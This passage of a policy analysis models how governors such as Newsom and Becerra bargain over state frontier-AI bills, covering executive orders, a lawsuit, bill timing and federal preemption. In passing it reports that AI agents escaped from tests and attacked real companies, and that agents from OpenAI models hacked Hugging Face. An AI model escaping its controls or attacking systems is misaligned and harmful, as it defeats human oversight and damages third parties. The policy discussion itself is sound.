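An executive order bypasses the legislature, not the veto, so it helps only a governor who wants to go further than legislators have. It also does much less than a law. In March 2026 Newsom ordered his administration to develop stronger AI standards for companies that sell to the state (Governor of California, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, 2026). When critics objected, his office replied that the order "does not create new regulations" (The Answer San Diego, *GOP lawmaker, think tank question order to regulate AI*).

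Newsom's September order had the same limit, because it told agencies to write recommendations and imposed nothing on developers. The order he announced on December 1 would save time only if the legislature passes a law and Becerra signs it, and Becerra could withdraw the order. When asked whether he was trying to influence the incoming administration, Newsom said he was doing his job in his own administration. The order would still put some pressure on Becerra, since he would have to stop work already started if he wanted a slower start.

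The attorney general can also act without a new law. White reports that Bonta has sued OpenAI, claiming it failed to secure and monitor models whose agents then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Voters elect the attorney general separately, and a governor can't veto a lawsuit. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and Bonta has to rely on statutes that governors have already signed.

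### Sending bills early

Legislators also have some control over when a governor has to decide. New York legislators could deliver a frontier bill to Hochul early in the year, which would cut her time to bargain, and California legislators could pass one in the spring instead of in the last days of the session.

However, the haggling model also implies a drawback to passing a bill early. A moderate governor signs a tough bill if a veto might end the bargaining. If sponsors send the bill in April, the governor can veto it knowing that they have until September to send a softer one. Bargaining is then less likely to collapse, so a governor who would have signed the tough bill has more reason to pretend to be an extreme one. Passing the bill late removes the second chance, so the governor must choose between the bill and existing law. That only helps sponsors who are fairly sure the governor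 prefers their bill.

### If Congress overrides the states

The analysis so far assumes that states remain free to regulate frontier AI, and Trump's December 2025 order doesn't take that freedom away. The order exempts state governments' own use of AI, according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*, so Newsom's purchasing order should be safer from it than SB 53 is. California's government sees Trump's order as a threat to SB 53, which is listed first among the laws at risk in the Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025).

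The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026 that would override nearly all state AI laws. Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) called it a wish list for an elusive bill from a divided Congress. In December, White still described Congress as seemingly unable to compromise. Congress therefore looks unlikely to override state laws in 2027, though a serious incident could push both Congress and the states to act.

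The effect would depend on the kind of federal law. If Congress set a ceiling, governors' views would not matter on the subjects it covered, and the four predictions would apply only to whatever Congress left to the states. If Congress set a minimum and let states go further, every state would be in the situation described in the second worked example. With a federal law at 0.5, the governor at 0.3 would have no reason to sign any bill, and a governor at 0.6 would have no reason to go past 0.7. So even a weak federal law that overrides no state laws could slow the states down.

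Governors may already be reacting to the possibility that Congress could soon make state laws irrelevant. One who half wants a law might sign it for that reason, while another might wait. The models don't predict which reaction is more common. Hochul and Pritzker both signed after Trump's order, but they seem to have wanted some law anyway.

### What the models can't predict

A model can predict how a governor's change of view will affect the next bill, but it can't predict the change itself. In 2025 the expert group that Newsom had appointed reported growing evidence of dangerous capabilities, and he still signed a mild law. Then AI agents escaped from tests and attacked real companies, and within weeks he was asking for a kill switch. On the invented scale, his ideal point may have moved from about 0.3 to 0.8. Nobody could have predicted this change from party control, override thresholds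 or his veto record.

Alarm can also fade. Becerra will probably decide on the main 2027 bills in September or October, about a year after the incidents that prompted them. If his ideal point falls from 0.8 in January to 0.6 by the fall, the strictest bill he will sign drops from the full bill to 0.7. Sponsors therefore have good reason to want a special session early in the year, even though an early bill gives him more room to negotiate.

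What counts as a strict bill can change too. The strictest bill to pass a legislature in 2024, SB 1047, had no cap on self-improving AI and did not put state evaluators inside companies. In 2026 California legislators were proposing both. A governor who would now sign all of SB 1047 could therefore still veto the strictest bill of 2027, and a count of vetoes would make that governor look as cautious as Newsom was in 2024.

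Alarm about AI is also affecting the companies, whose opposition helped defeat SB 1047. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown in AI development and several industry leaders had endorsed the idea, according to Kuang. Becker says AI companies have told him they are "terrified" of the current path. If some of them support a cap that also binds their competitors, a governor loses one of the main reasons to veto it. But if they decide that SB 27 would bind only California companies, they could oppose it as strongly as OpenAI opposed SB 1047.
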